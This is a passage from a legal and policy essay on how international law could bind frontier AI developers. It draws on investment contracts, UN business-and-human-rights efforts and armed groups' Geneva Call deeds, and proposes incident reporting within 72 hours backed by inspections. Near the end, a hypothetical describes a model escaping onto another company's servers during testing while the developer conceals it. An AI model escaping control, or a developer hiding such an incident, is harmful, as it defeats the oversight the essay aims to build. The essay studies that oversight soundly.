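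An AI safety contract would also reverse the roles, because it is meant to let a state or an agency enforce duties against the company, whereas Texaco was enforcing rights against a state. Dupuy's third step mentions only rights. His logic seems to cover duties too, since a company that relies on a contract under international law can hardly object when the other side does the same. However, *Texaco* did not test this.

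### What national courts have said about customary law

International law also includes custom, the rules that arise from the general practice of states when they regard that practice as legally required. There is no settled customary rule on frontier AI safety, but the cases on custom are still relevant because judges have had to consider whether a company can break a customary rule.

In the United States, these cases arose under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear civil claims by foreigners over violations of international law. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), victims of terrorist attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused a Jordanian bank of financing the attackers. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that plaintiffs could not use the statute against foreign companies. Justice Kennedy, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined,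 doubted that international law makes companies liable but did not decide the question.

In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six men from Mali sued two American companies, Nestlé USA and Cargill, under the Alien Tort Statute. The men said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, and that the companies had helped the farms. They lost because general business decisions made in the United States were too weak a link to abuses abroad. But five justices indicated that American companies had no special immunity under the statute.

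The U.S. Supreme Court largely closed that opening in June 2026 with *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology in California that helped the Chinese government find and torture them. Six justices held that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms, because that power belongs to Congress. They left in place three old categories that Congress probably had in mind when it passed the statute: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The Court noted that it had never itself created a claim under the statute, though many plaintiffs had obtained large settlements.

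The Supreme Court's Cisco ruling leaves open whether international law binds companies. The majority's reasoning rests on who may create a claim, and it would block the same claim against an individual. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that all sides agreed that Cisco would have violated international norms if the allegations were true. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the ruling too broadly, as denying that companies can be liable at all. But a foreigner harmed by an American developer now has little hope of suing under this statute unless Congress acts, and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law or another statute.

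Canada's Supreme Court was more receptive in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean workers alleged that they had been forced to work at a mine in which Nevsun, a Canadian company, held a majority stake. Nevsun asked the courts to throw out the claims based on customary law before trial. The judges refused by five votes to four, because it was not "plain and obvious" that such claims against a company would fail. That is a low threshold for claimants to meet. The case settled later that year, so no court decided whether Nevsun had broken a customary rule. Matos also points out that neither the leading judgment nor the scholarship it cited explained how a customary duty comes to bind a company.

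### The argument over corporate personality

Scholars disagree about what duties companies have under international law today, and about whether "subject of international law" is a useful idea. Andrew Clapham believes that companies already have duties under international criminal law. He relies on the judgments of American military tribunals at Nuremberg, in a passage quoted in Duruigbo's *Corporate Accountability and Liability for International Human Rights Abuses* (2008). He adds that no delegation at the 1998 Rome conference, which created the International Criminal Court, challenged the assumption that international criminal law binds companies.

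Duruigbo doubts that silence at a conference proves so much. The delegates in Rome also gave the new court jurisdiction over human beings only, and the defendants at Nuremberg were industrialists and managers, not their firms. Clapham can reply that a company may have a duty even if a court has no jurisdiction over it. That reply is sound, but he still has little evidence that states accept such duties.

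According to Matos, José Alvarez objects to starting from legal personality because it cannot explain when or why a particular duty applies and may hide differences between kinds of actors. Matos adds that arguing from personality is circular, because if a subject is anything that holds international rights or duties, calling a company a subject cannot explain how it got them. This seems right and, like the International Court's 1949 opinion, it lets the drafter of an AI agreement defend one specific duty without settling the general status of companies.

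Markos Karavias provides a way to test such a duty. Matos summarises his definition as three conditions:

- The duty exists in international law and applies directly to the company's conduct.
- A breach makes the company itself responsible under international law.
- A court or tribunal dealing with the breach can apply international law.

It must be possible to create the tribunal, but it does not have to exist yet. The 2023 White House commitments fail the first condition. A 72-hour reporting duty would meet all three if a treaty addressed it to developers, made them answerable for a breach, and allowed a tribunal to apply the treaty to them.

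The third condition has been the hardest to put into practice. In *Business, Human Rights, and Transitional Justice*, Aparac (2022) objects that companies can sue states before some international courts and tribunals, while states and individuals cannot bring claims against companies before any international mechanism. This is slightly too strong, because a state can sometimes bring a counterclaim when an investor sues it. But the company has to sue first, so a developer could avoid scrutiny by not suing.

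### Which routes are open to an AI developer today

No developer can become a party to the Council of Europe's AI convention, but states could write a treaty that admits companies. Each participating state would have to consent to the treaty, normally by ratifying it. The treaty would need rules on company consent, breach and withdrawal, and its own tribunal, since only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. Matos objects in principle to giving companies a share in lawmaking, because they pursue their own interests and may have a legal duty to do so. A treaty could meet much of this objection by letting developers accept duties without giving them a vote on the text.

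Duties imposed by treaty have a firmer legal basis, but they too require a new treaty, which in practice the host state has to ratify. Governments may hesitate because, as Carlos Vázquez has argued, direct duties can weaken their control over companies. States could also make the duty depend on the developer's acceptance. According to Matos, a few existing obligations of private actors work this way because states chose to make consent a condition.

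A Security Council resolution can make ratification unnecessary. Dörr and Matos both accept that resolutions can bind private persons, and in the Lebanese case a resolution took the place of a missing ratification. But a resolution on frontier AI would need the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, to vote for it or abstain, because each has a veto.

A contract is the only one of the three routes that a developer could take without a new treaty. It needs one willing state or international body with the legal power to sign and accept arbitration. Companies exploring the deep seabed already work under contracts with an international body. The developer's host state does not have to sign, although it may be able to forbid or obstruct the contract's performance. The developer would owe its duties only to the other signatories, so a neighbouring country worried about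 an escaped model would have no claim unless the contract gave it one.

Dupuy's theory can still be challenged, but the contract need not depend on it. The drafters could name a national law, preferably not the host state's, to apply if a tribunal decided that international law could not govern the agreement. The developer would then still have to submit its report within 72 hours.

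## The UN's attempts to write duties for corporations

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. For about fifty years, governments and UN experts have also tried to write rules on human rights, labour, bribery and foreign investment for tens of thousands of companies that have signed nothing. Like anyone drafting an incident-reporting treaty for AI, they had to settle whether the company or its government owes the duty, and who decides that the company has broken it.

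### The draft Code of Conduct

The first attempt followed a dispute over foreign investment. In December 1972 Salvador Allende, the president of Chile, told the UN General Assembly that ITT, an American telecommunications company, had plotted to keep him from taking office. Many governments of newly independent countries shared his fear of powerful foreign companies. In 1974 the UN set up a Commission on Transnational Corporations, with 48 member states, and a research centre to support it. Work on a code of conduct began in 1977.

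The draft set out duties for both companies and governments. Companies were to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they worked, keep out of politics, pay no bribes, protect consumers and the environment, and disclose information about their finances and structure. Governments were to treat foreign companies fairly and compensate them for nationalised property. Developing countries wanted the code to be binding and their own law to decide the compensation, while Western governments wanted a voluntary code that referred to international law on compensation.

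The code's enforcement provisions were weak. Governments would publicise the code, take it into account in their own laws and report to the Commission. The Commission could clarify a provision on request but could not draw conclusions about the conduct of the parties whose dispute had prompted the request. This meant that only a national authority could have found that a particular company had paid a bribe.

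The negotiators agreed on most of the code's text but never on its legal force or its reference to international law. The code would have given investors protection in exchange for duties. But after the debt crisis of the 1980s, developing countries competed for foreign investment, and hundreds of bilateral treaties gave investors that protection without the duties. In 1992 the diplomats consulting on the draft concluded that consensus was impossible, and the UN merged the research centre into another department. An AI agreement that offers developers a benefit in exchange for safety duties could fail in the same way if they can get the benefit elsewhere.

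### The Global Compact

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan tried persuasion instead, launching the Global Compact in July 2000. A company joins by having its chief executive write a letter supporting the Compact's principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. More than 20,000 companies take part. Joining creates no legal duties, and the UN office that runs the Compact does not verify how companies behave.

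The office does enforce one rule, which is that every participant must report each year on what it has done to apply the principles. If a company misses the deadline, the office publicly lists it as "non-communicating", then removes it if the report still does not arrive. It has removed thousands of companies this way, though they can apply to rejoin.

Removal from a list is a mild penalty, but it is more than the White House or Seoul commitments provide for. The rule works because anyone can see when an annual report is missing. A duty to report incidents is harder to enforce, because an agency that receives no report cannot tell whether the developer has hidden an incident or has had none.

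The office is far more cautious about acting on a company's conduct. It has a procedure for allegations of serious abuse and can remove a company whose participation damages the Compact's reputation. In 2009 campaigners asked it to act against PetroChina, a Chinese oil company, over its parent company's business in Sudan during the conflict in Darfur. The office declined, and PetroChina stayed in the Compact.

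### The Norms of 2003

In August 2003 the UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a body of 26 independent experts, approved a stricter set of Norms for transnational corporations and other businesses. As Vázquez (2005) explains in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, the experts phrased the rules as commands, but the text would have had no binding force even if governments had approved it. The experts hoped that a treaty or customary law would later make the rules binding.

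Under the Norms, companies were not to engage in or benefit from war crimes, torture or forced labour, and were not to pay bribes. They had to pay workers enough for an adequate standard of living and make sure their products were safe. They also had to contribute to people's rights to food, water, health, housing and education. Companies would adopt matching internal rules, report on them and write them into contracts with suppliers. UN bodies would monitor compliance, partly through mechanisms that did not yet exist. Companies would compensate people they had harmed, and national courts or international tribunals would apply the Norms when assessing damages.

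Business groups attacked the Norms at once. The United States Council for International Business, a lobby group, complained that they would shift responsibility from governments to companies, "effectively privatizing the enforcement of human rights laws". Its president pointed out that nobody knew who would enforce them. In April 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, the 53-state body to which the Sub-Commission reported, stated that it had not requested the Norms, that as a draft proposal they had "no legal standing", and that the Sub-Commission should not monitor compliance with them.

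Vázquez attributes the outcome largely to corporate opposition, but he agrees with the critics that the Norms went well beyond existing law. He also finds some of the duties too vague to apply. International treaties require states to fulfil economic and social rights gradually, as far as their resources allow. If a company had the same duty, it might have to pay the highest wages it could afford, and somebody would then have to decide how much profit it could keep. A duty on AI developers to reduce catastrophic risk "as far as possible" would raise the same difficulty, because it doesn't specify when a developer has done enough.

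### Why states resist direct duties

The failure of the Norms led Vázquez to a more general argument. He accepts that states can impose duties directly on companies if they agree to do so, but he doubts whether they will ever do it in a form that works, and he sees only two possibilities.

One kind of corporate duty is enforced by an effective international body. Under the usual system, only the state answers for a breach of international law, so a government that decides to break a rule can tell its nationals to go along and shield them from the consequences. An international penalty on the company itself removes this control over compliance. If a developer faced a large fine for concealing an escaped model, its government could no longer count on its silence.

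Vázquez compares this change to the founding of the United States. Under the Articles of Confederation, the central government could give orders only to the states, which often ignored them. The Constitution let it bind individuals directly and gave it courts to enforce its laws, and the founders saw this as the difference between a treaty and a nation. Governments would also lose what Vázquez calls an escape valve. International law sometimes develops because states break an old rule and others come to accept the new practice. That can't happen if an outside body punishes every breach. He therefore expects states to accept such enforcement only for acts they are sure they will never want to excuse, such as torture.

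The other possibility is a duty that no international body enforces. States obey many such rules because they have agreed to them, benefit when others comply, fear retaliation, and need a reputation for keeping their word among fewer than 200 governments that deal with one another constantly. These pressures are much weaker for a company that never agreed to the rule, is one of many thousands, and has to survive in a competitive market. Vázquez expects companies to obey a costly rule only if breaking it costs them more. A widely ignored duty would do nothing for human rights and would make international law look trivial.

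Supporters of direct duties reject parts of this. Steven Ratner, whose case Vázquez considers the most complete, argues that states already recognise corporate rights and duties in some fields and that no theory prevents them from adding more. David Weissbrodt, the Norms' principal author, and his co-author Muria Kruger thought rules that nobody can yet enforce were still useful, because soft law can build the consensus a treaty needs. Few supporters would count the loss of state control as an objection, since they turned to international law because some governments could not or would not protect their own people.

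Vázquez also gives too little weight to national courts. States can define a company's duty in a treaty and let domestic judges enforce it, as they have done for decades with shipowners' liability for oil spills. That arrangement needs no new international body, and governments have accepted it. But the host state still controls its own courts, so the arrangement helps least when that state doesn't want the duty enforced.

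### The Guiding Principles

In 2005 Annan appointed the political scientist John Ruggie to find an approach that both governments and companies would accept. Ruggie soon abandoned the Norms. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed his Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights without a vote in June 2011. Under the principles, states have a legal duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Ruggie based the companies' responsibility on what society expects of them. The text expressly creates no new obligations under international law.

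Under the principles, companies are supposed to carry out due diligence, which means looking for ways their work could harm people, acting on what they find, checking whether the measures helped and reporting the results. No UN body decides complaints against companies. The principles survived because governments gave up no control and companies faced no new liability at the UN.

Legislatures have nevertheless turned parts of the principles into law. A 2017 French statute requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm, and people harmed by a company's failure to do so can sue. California later imposed a similar requirement for AI safety frameworks. The principles also remain in wide use. The UN's 2024 forum on business and human rights drew nearly 4,000 participants, according to the UN Human Rights Council, and included a consultation on how governments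 and companies buy and deploy AI.

Governments wary of a treaty can now point to the principles as the accepted standard. The *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, delivered at the treaty talks in October 2025, reaffirmed the government's commitment to implementing them.

### The binding treaty

On 26 June 2014 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution from Ecuador and South Africa to set up a working group, open to all states, that would draft a binding treaty on business and human rights. Twenty states voted in favour, including China and India, 14 voted against, and 13 abstained. The opponents included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, so apart from China, the countries that now host most of the leading AI developers opposed the project from the start.

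The working group considered binding companies directly. In a 2017 paper, its Ecuadorian chair listed obligations for companies and raised the possibility of an international court to hear cases against them. But from 2018 onwards, the full drafts gave the main duties to states.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2023), still the base text in 2026, would impose obligations on companies only indirectly, through states, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does for developers. Article 6 would require states to pass laws that prevent abuse by companies and make them carry out due diligence. Article 8 would require states to make companies liable in national law. States would have less choice about how to impose obligations than under the Council of Europe's convention, because a voluntary code would not satisfy Article 8. A committee of experts would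 review states' reports and make recommendations, but it could not rule against a company.

A British case shows what the treaty could change. *From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making* (Sudhoff, 2026) describes how 24 migrant workers sued companies in the Dyson household appliance group over alleged forced labour and abuse at suppliers' factories in Malaysia. The companies argued that the case belonged in Malaysia. An appeal court allowed it to proceed in England, where the group had taken key decisions and kept relevant documents, but the argument over jurisdiction alone was very expensive. Sudhoff, who supports the treaty, wants it to limit such objections and make it easier for victims to obtain evidence.

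#### Who takes part and what divides them

Sixty-three states, about a third of the UN's members, attended the October 2025 session, according to *UN negotiations caught between corporate lobby and the struggle for global justice* (Sudhoff, 2025). Some attended and spoke for the first time, according to Linda Wood's account, published by Backer (2025). After the April 2026 consultations, Sudhoff was still calling on the EU and Germany to join the negotiations officially. Companies have no vote, but business associations attend as non-governmental organisations and have opposed the treaty throughout. The campaign group Friends of the Earth International, in *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, regards their presence as corporate capture of the talks.

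For years the delegations could not agree which companies the treaty should cover. Some wanted only transnational corporations, as the 2014 resolution implied, while others wanted every business. A rule limited to transnational corporations would also have to define them, and a company might restructure itself to avoid meeting the definition. In April 2026 the legal experts advising the working group proposed looking at a company's activities instead of its structure, and Sudhoff reports that this brought the delegations noticeably closer to agreement.

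States also disagree about how broad the treaty should be. Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* (2026) describes a May consultation attended by 35 states. Palestine, Colombia and Mexico wanted broader protection for victims and a treaty that covered all business activities. Japan, Saudi Arabia and Russia argued for a narrower text, and some participants resisted mentioning recent legal developments on climate change. Shortly before the next session, CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations, considered that victims' access to justice, environmental rights and responsibility for suppliers around the world were still not adequately addressed.

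#### The October 2026 session

The twelfth session, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026, ended without a treaty. The states unanimously approved a plan for a new draft, three further consultations and another round of talks in October 2027, according to Rusca (2026) in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*.

The idea of an international court for companies nevertheless returned. Cuba and Palestine supported one, and campaigners told Rusca that other delegations had shown interest. Huruy (2026) also reports in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* that the idea is gaining ground in Geneva. Like Aparac, the court's supporters object that companies have international protection for their investments while the people they harm have no comparable forum. But the states agreed only on a timetable, and after twelve years the draft before them still leaves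 enforcement against companies to national authorities, roughly as Vázquez would have predicted.

### What changes with only a handful of companies

Some of these obstacles would be smaller in an agreement on frontier AI. The long dispute over which companies to cover arose because the treaty has to fit banks, mines and clothing brands. An AI agreement could identify developers by what they do, such as how much computation they use to train a model, as the EU's AI Act already does. It could even name them. A single narrow duty would also be easier to write. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an escaped model would mean much the same for every developer, unlike a right to health, which means different things for a mining company and a supermarket.

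Supervision would also be more practical. No UN office could examine the conduct of the Global Compact's 20,000 participants, but Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments using only public documents. An agency with access to the developers could examine them in much more detail.

One half of Vázquez's argument is also weaker when only a few companies are involved. He expects companies to ignore unenforced rules partly because they never agreed to them and partly because nobody notices one offender among thousands. But a dozen frontier developers could each consent, and their rivals, customers and governments would notice if one broke its promise. Vázquez also observes that companies comply with contracts more readily than with other rules, and cites research suggesting that they do so largely regardless of whether a court could enforce them.

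Competition would still tempt developers to cut corners on safety, perhaps more than in most industries. The threat of retaliation, which helps make states comply with agreements, would be of little use here. If one developer broke a promise to pause a dangerous training run, the others could retaliate in the same way only by resuming their own, which would put the public in more danger. Signatories would need a penalty that does not require them to abandon the same precautions.

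States would still be reluctant, and the small number of AI companies could make them more so. A government can usually tolerate an international body disciplining one clothing manufacturer among hundreds, but perhaps not a developer on which its own security depends. Rules on AI are also new and contested, so governments will want to remain free to depart from them. They would probably accept a reporting duty more readily than a limit on training, because they could still decide how to respond, but they would lose the option of secrecy.

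Lobbying would not disappear either. Business groups helped defeat the Norms even though they had to represent thousands of companies with different interests. A few wealthy developers could coordinate much more easily.

The UN's negotiators could never have collected signatures from every transnational corporation, so they had to choose between binding companies without their consent and binding only states. An international agency could realistically ask every frontier AI developer to sign a safety agreement, but a developer that refused would not be bound unless a state imposed the same duty by law, as the EU has done.

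## How armed groups bind themselves without ratifying

The law of war has a much longer history than AI policy of dealing with organisations that cannot join treaties. Only states can ratify the Geneva Conventions, but rebels and other armed groups fight in most of today's wars. States gave these groups some duties without asking them, and also created ways for them to accept more. The imposed duties apply to every group, but no inspectors check compliance. Some groups that accepted more duties have let outsiders into their weapons stores.

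### Duties without consent

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mostly regulate wars between states. Article 3, known as Common Article 3 because it appears in all four, covers wars within a country, such as a government's fight against rebels. It obliges "each Party to the conflict", including the rebels, to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting or has stopped. It forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and executions without a proper trial, and requires both sides to care for the wounded. Governments feared that giving rebels duties would also give them recognition, so the article states that applying it does not affect the parties' legal status.

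The article does not explain why it binds a group that never agreed to it. Lawyers have offered four main explanations, each with a weakness:

1. A government that ratifies a treaty commits everyone under its jurisdiction, including people who later rebel. The group's duties then rest on the authority of the government it is trying to overthrow.
2. A group that governs territory takes on the duties that come with governing. This leaves out groups that hold no territory.
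3. The basic rules are custom and bind every organised party to a war. According to Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, a Red Cross study had identified at least 140 customary rules for armed groups by 2005. But custom cannot explain why a group must obey a rule that states have only just written.
4. The group has accepted the rules itself. This explanation does not reach a group that refuses.

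The argument that armed groups are bound by treaties their state has ratified would apply to a frontier developer only if its host state joined the agreement. Arguments from territorial control and customary law do not help, because developers do not govern territory and there is no settled custom on frontier AI safety. If the host state stays out, consent is the most promising basis left for binding the developer.

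None of these explanations gives anyone the job of checking what a group does. Bongard and Somer point out that neither Common Article 3 nor Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty that expanded the article's rules, provides for monitoring. Under Common Article 3, an impartial body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) may offer its services, but the parties may turn it down.

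### Special agreements

Common Article 3 also encourages the warring parties to adopt more of the Geneva rules through "special agreements" with one another. A guide by the ICRC (2014) lists these among its legal tools for increasing respect for the law, along with unilateral declarations and codes of conduct.

Bongard and Somer compared several humanitarian agreements with armed groups. The agreements differ in who decides whether to investigate an alleged violation, which matters to anyone drafting an inspection clause. In Bosnia in 1992, the parties promised to open an enquiry whenever they learned of an alleged violation. In a 1998 agreement between the Philippine government and the National Democratic Front, a communist-led rebel movement, a joint committee had to agree by consensus before it could investigate, so either side could block an investigation of itself. A 2002 agreement in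 Sudan let the coordinator of an outside verification mission decide which serious allegations to pursue, and made the reports public.

An armed group can also make an agreement with an international organisation. In 2010 the Justice and Equality Movement, a rebel group in Darfur, signed a memorandum with the UN on protecting children. The group promised to monitor itself and to let the UN monitor it. An AI developer's agreement with an international agency could have the same structure.

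#### The Lomé accord and the Colombian peace deal

It is less clear whether such agreements are binding under international law. *Special agreements as a means of enhancing compliance with IHL* (2015) argues that international law governs special agreements, but courts and governments have taken different views of broader peace deals.

In July 1999, the government of Sierra Leone and the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army known for mutilating civilians, signed a peace accord in Lomé, Togo, that promised the fighters an amnesty. The UN, several states and regional organisations signed as "moral guarantors", although the UN's representative added that the amnesty did not cover war crimes or crimes against humanity. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and the government set up, later charged two commanders, Morris Kallon and Brima Bazzy Kamara. They argued that the accord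 was a treaty and that the court had to respect the amnesty.

The court's appeal judges rejected this in March 2004. The government had treated the rebels as a faction within the country, and no other state had recognised them as an entity it could have legal relations with. The guarantors had not taken on legal duties by signing. The judges accepted that Common Article 3 binds rebels as custom, but did not think this gave them the capacity to make treaties. The international lawyer Antonio Cassese criticised the ruling, partly because the article itself invites rebels to make agreements.

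Colombia's government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, tried to avoid this uncertainty. In May 2016 they announced that they would sign their peace agreement as a special agreement under Common Article 3 and deposit it with the Swiss government. The FARC wanted to keep a future government from abandoning the deal. Voters narrowly rejected the first version in October, and the two sides signed a revised one in November.

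Much of the Colombian agreement concerns land reform, drugs and political participation, which have little to do with the Geneva Conventions, so calling it a "special agreement" under those conventions is open to challenge. Its domestic protection came from a 2017 constitutional amendment, which required state bodies to carry out the agreement in good faith for three full presidential terms. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment.

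A developer that wants an agreement under international law should therefore say so in the text, as the Colombians did. Distinguished witnesses will not give a contract that status, just as the League of Nations' involvement did not turn the Anglo-Iranian oil concession into a treaty. But the Lomé judges also considered how other states regarded the rebels, and a company's contract with its own government might fail on that point whatever the text said. An agreement with a foreign state or an international body would be safer.

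### The Polisario Front's declaration

Another treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, lets some armed groups bring the rules into force by their own declaration. It treats certain wars of national liberation as international conflicts, and Article 96(3) allows an "authority representing a people" in such a war to send a declaration to Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official documents as its depositary. The Geneva Conventions and the Protocol then apply to the group immediately and bind both sides equally. The group has the same rights and duties under them as a state party.

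For decades, no armed group managed to use this route. South Africa's African National Congress and the Palestine Liberation Organization, among others, tried to commit themselves to the Geneva rules, but Article 96(3) requires the group's opponent to be a party to the Protocol, and the states they were fighting were not (Fortin 2015, *Unilateral Declaration by Polisario under API accepted by Swiss Federal Council*).

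The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, promised in 1975 to respect the Geneva Conventions in its conflict with Morocco. Morocco ratified the Protocol in 2011. The Polisario deposited a declaration on 23 June 2015, and three days later the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2015) confirmed that it had taken effect. Switzerland reasoned that the people of Western Sahara had a right to self-determination, that the Polisario represented them, and that Morocco was an "alien occupying power", according to an internal Swiss memorandum described in Oxford University Press's *Wars of national liberation* (2018).

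Morocco objected and denied that the declaration had any effect. Article 96(3) does not require the opposing state's agreement, but it also doesn't specify who decides whether a group qualifies. According to *The Polisario Front and the Future of Article 1(4)*, a note in the Texas Law Review, Switzerland, the depositary, has decided this in practice. Its opinion is not a court judgment, however, and Morocco can continue to dispute it.

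Fortin stresses that the Polisario did not become a party to the treaties and that Switzerland did not recognise it as a state. The Polisario still acquired treaty duties towards Morocco. An AI treaty could include a similar article, under which the treaty's safety duties apply to a developer from the day it deposits a declaration. The article should apply even if the host state has not joined, or a developer could have to wait for ratification, as the Polisario did.

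Governments may dislike such an article enough to reject the whole treaty. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, and Ronald Reagan cited the provision on liberation wars when he advised the Senate against it. He feared that it would politicise humanitarian law and endanger civilians. The United States could refuse to ratify an AI treaty over a similar article.

### The Deed of Commitment, clause by clause

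The most developed system for voluntary promises by armed groups is run by a Swiss non-governmental organisation, Geneva Call, rather than under a treaty. Geneva Call grew out of the campaign against landmines in 2000. Armed groups were laying mines, but the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, could not directly forbid the groups to use them. Geneva Call wrote a parallel text, the Deed of Commitment, for the groups to sign. It now has five deeds, on anti-personnel mines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation.

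An armed group's political and military leaders sign Geneva Call's deed of commitment, usually in the room in Geneva's city hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. They cannot change the text. According to Geneva Call's *Deeds of Commitment*, a group can sign only if its orders reach every level of command and Geneva Call's staff can freely enter its territory. Geneva Call signs as a witness and regards the deed as a unilateral declaration by the group, not an agreement between the signatories.

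The Canton of Geneva also signs an armed group's deed with Geneva Call and keeps it in its archives. The deed on health care takes effect when the canton receives it. The canton has no duty to enforce the deed, but because it holds the deed, the group cannot quietly replace the text.

**Orders and sanctions.** Clause 9 of the health care deed requires leaders to issue the necessary orders, train their fighters, investigate violations and punish those responsible. Commanders answer for their subordinates. An implementation plan sets a date for each measure.

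**Reporting.** Clause 10 requires the group to provide the information and reports needed for monitoring. Signatories of the mine deed report their stockpiles, possible violations and progress in clearing mines on a standard form modelled on the one states use under the Ottawa Convention.

**Inspection visits.** The same clause lets Geneva Call and its partners inspect all areas where the group operates. Under the mine deed, Geneva Call can decide on its own to investigate because the group consented when it signed. Only pressing security concerns can justify keeping inspectors out. The Ottawa Convention is weaker here, since a majority of its member states must vote for a fact-finding mission and the inspected state may protect sensitive areas.

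Clause 12 of the Geneva Call deed repeats the assurance in Common Article 3 that the commitment does not change the group's legal status, which makes the deed easier for governments to tolerate. Under clause 13, Geneva Call may publicise whether the group has complied. It normally raises violations in private first, and publicises them or repudiates the deed only in serious and persistent cases.

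### How well the groups have kept their promises

In September 2026, Geneva Call's list contained 118 signatures, 54 of them on the mine deed. They came from about 70 groups, since many had signed more than one deed, and some of those groups no longer exist. No signature is later than 2024. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 15 new written commitments that year, and those it describes are unilateral declarations, which can be a first step towards a deed.

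The clearest results concern mines. Signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by early 2012, according to Bongard and Somer. In January 2019 the Polisario destroyed its last 2,485 mines, which brought the total to 20,493, according to Geneva Call's *About us*. That must be the total for the Polisario alone, since all signatories together had already passed 20,000 by 2012.

Bongard and Somer also report that 38 of the first 41 signatories had supplied information about their compliance. Nearly every state in the Ottawa Convention had filed its first report, but only 54% to 79% filed the annual updates. However, the states had stricter requirements.

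By then, Geneva Call had found only one signatory in breach of the mine ban, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. A mission went there in 2002 after allegations that the group was using mines. The government did not let the foreign experts reach the sites, but the group admitted that its fighters set off explosives by pulling strings and argued that the deed allowed this. The mission found that the deed banned some of these devices because victims could trigger them by accident, and the group agreed to stop using them.

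New allegations led to a second mission in November 2009, more than a year after the reported explosions. The mission confirmed the use of anti-personnel mines in two incidents. It thought that forces associated with the group were probably involved in one, but could not prove it. At a 2014 meeting described by Geneva Call (2014), the group reported that it had changed its code of conduct in response to the missions. Geneva Call told the same meeting that all signatories but one had kept the ban, although it had received allegations against two.

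This record comes almost entirely from Geneva Call, where Bongard and Somer worked. They acknowledge that monitoring was limited. By 2012 staff had visited 29 of the 41 signatories. Seven of the others had dissolved soon after signing, and governments had blocked access to the remaining five. Money was also short, and mines are small enough to hide. In Puntland, a region of Somalia, inspectors looked for mines that Ethiopia had allegedly supplied and found only the 48 the authorities had declared. Specialists later destroyed another 460 there, so the declaration may have been incomplete.

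Monitoring is still limited. In 2025 Geneva Call worked with 186 armed groups but carried out only nine full compliance reviews, in addition to its routine checks. It has never repudiated a deed. That may be because the groups have behaved well, but Geneva Call also has a reason to avoid denouncing them, since it needs their permission to enter their territory.

Self-selection is a further problem, because groups that never wanted to use mines give up the least by signing. Geneva Call's entry conditions add to this by excluding groups that it cannot visit or that cannot control their fighters. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, examines why groups sign and whether signing changes what they do. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, signing appears to steer armed groups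 away from mines, whereas governments that joined the Ottawa Convention may have complied because they were not using mines anyway. This is the best independent evidence that a deed can change behaviour, though it covers only one weapon.

Groups that have not signed continue to cause harm. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that armed groups used anti-personnel mines in ten countries that belong to the Ottawa Convention and in non-members India, Myanmar and Pakistan. AP's *As conflict worsens in eastern Congo, 2 armed groups pledge to respect civilians* reports that M23, the best-known rebel group in eastern Congo, had not engaged with Geneva Call when two smaller groups signed deeds in 2024.

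### What a similar deed would add for AI developers

Suppose a developer has deposited a declaration with a neutral government, promising to report serious incidents to an international agency within 72 hours and to admit the agency's inspectors. A model then escapes onto another company's servers during testing, and the developer says nothing. The other company notices strange activity and tells the agency. The agency demands an explanation from the developer, sends inspectors to examine its logs, and publishes what they find.

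If the developer had only issued a press release, the agency could ask the same questions, but the developer could decline to answer without breaking any promise. Under the declaration, the developer would already have agreed to give the agency access. The declaration's text would also be fixed, whereas the Seoul signatories write and revise their own safety frameworks. Managers would also have to turn the promise into instructions to staff, which is easier for a company than for a scattered guerrilla force.

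The declaration's legal force would be less certain. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, because it had intended to be bound. No court has extended this rule to a company. Even if a court did, an agency whose inspectors were refused entry could only publicise the refusal, unless the declaration also accepted a tribunal's jurisdiction.

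Publicity might hurt a developer more than a rebel army, because a developer has customers and investors. If the developer had told them it was complying, inspectors' findings that it was not could also support a case under the laws against deception. In that respect, a deed could work better for companies than for armed groups.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to reasons for signing. Armed groups often want recognition that governments deny them, and a signing ceremony in Geneva gives them some. A spokesman for one of the Congolese groups told AP that the group hoped to correct people's preconceptions about resistance groups. The heads of AI companies already meet with presidents, so a developer would probably need a more practical reason to sign, such as access to customers or government contracts.

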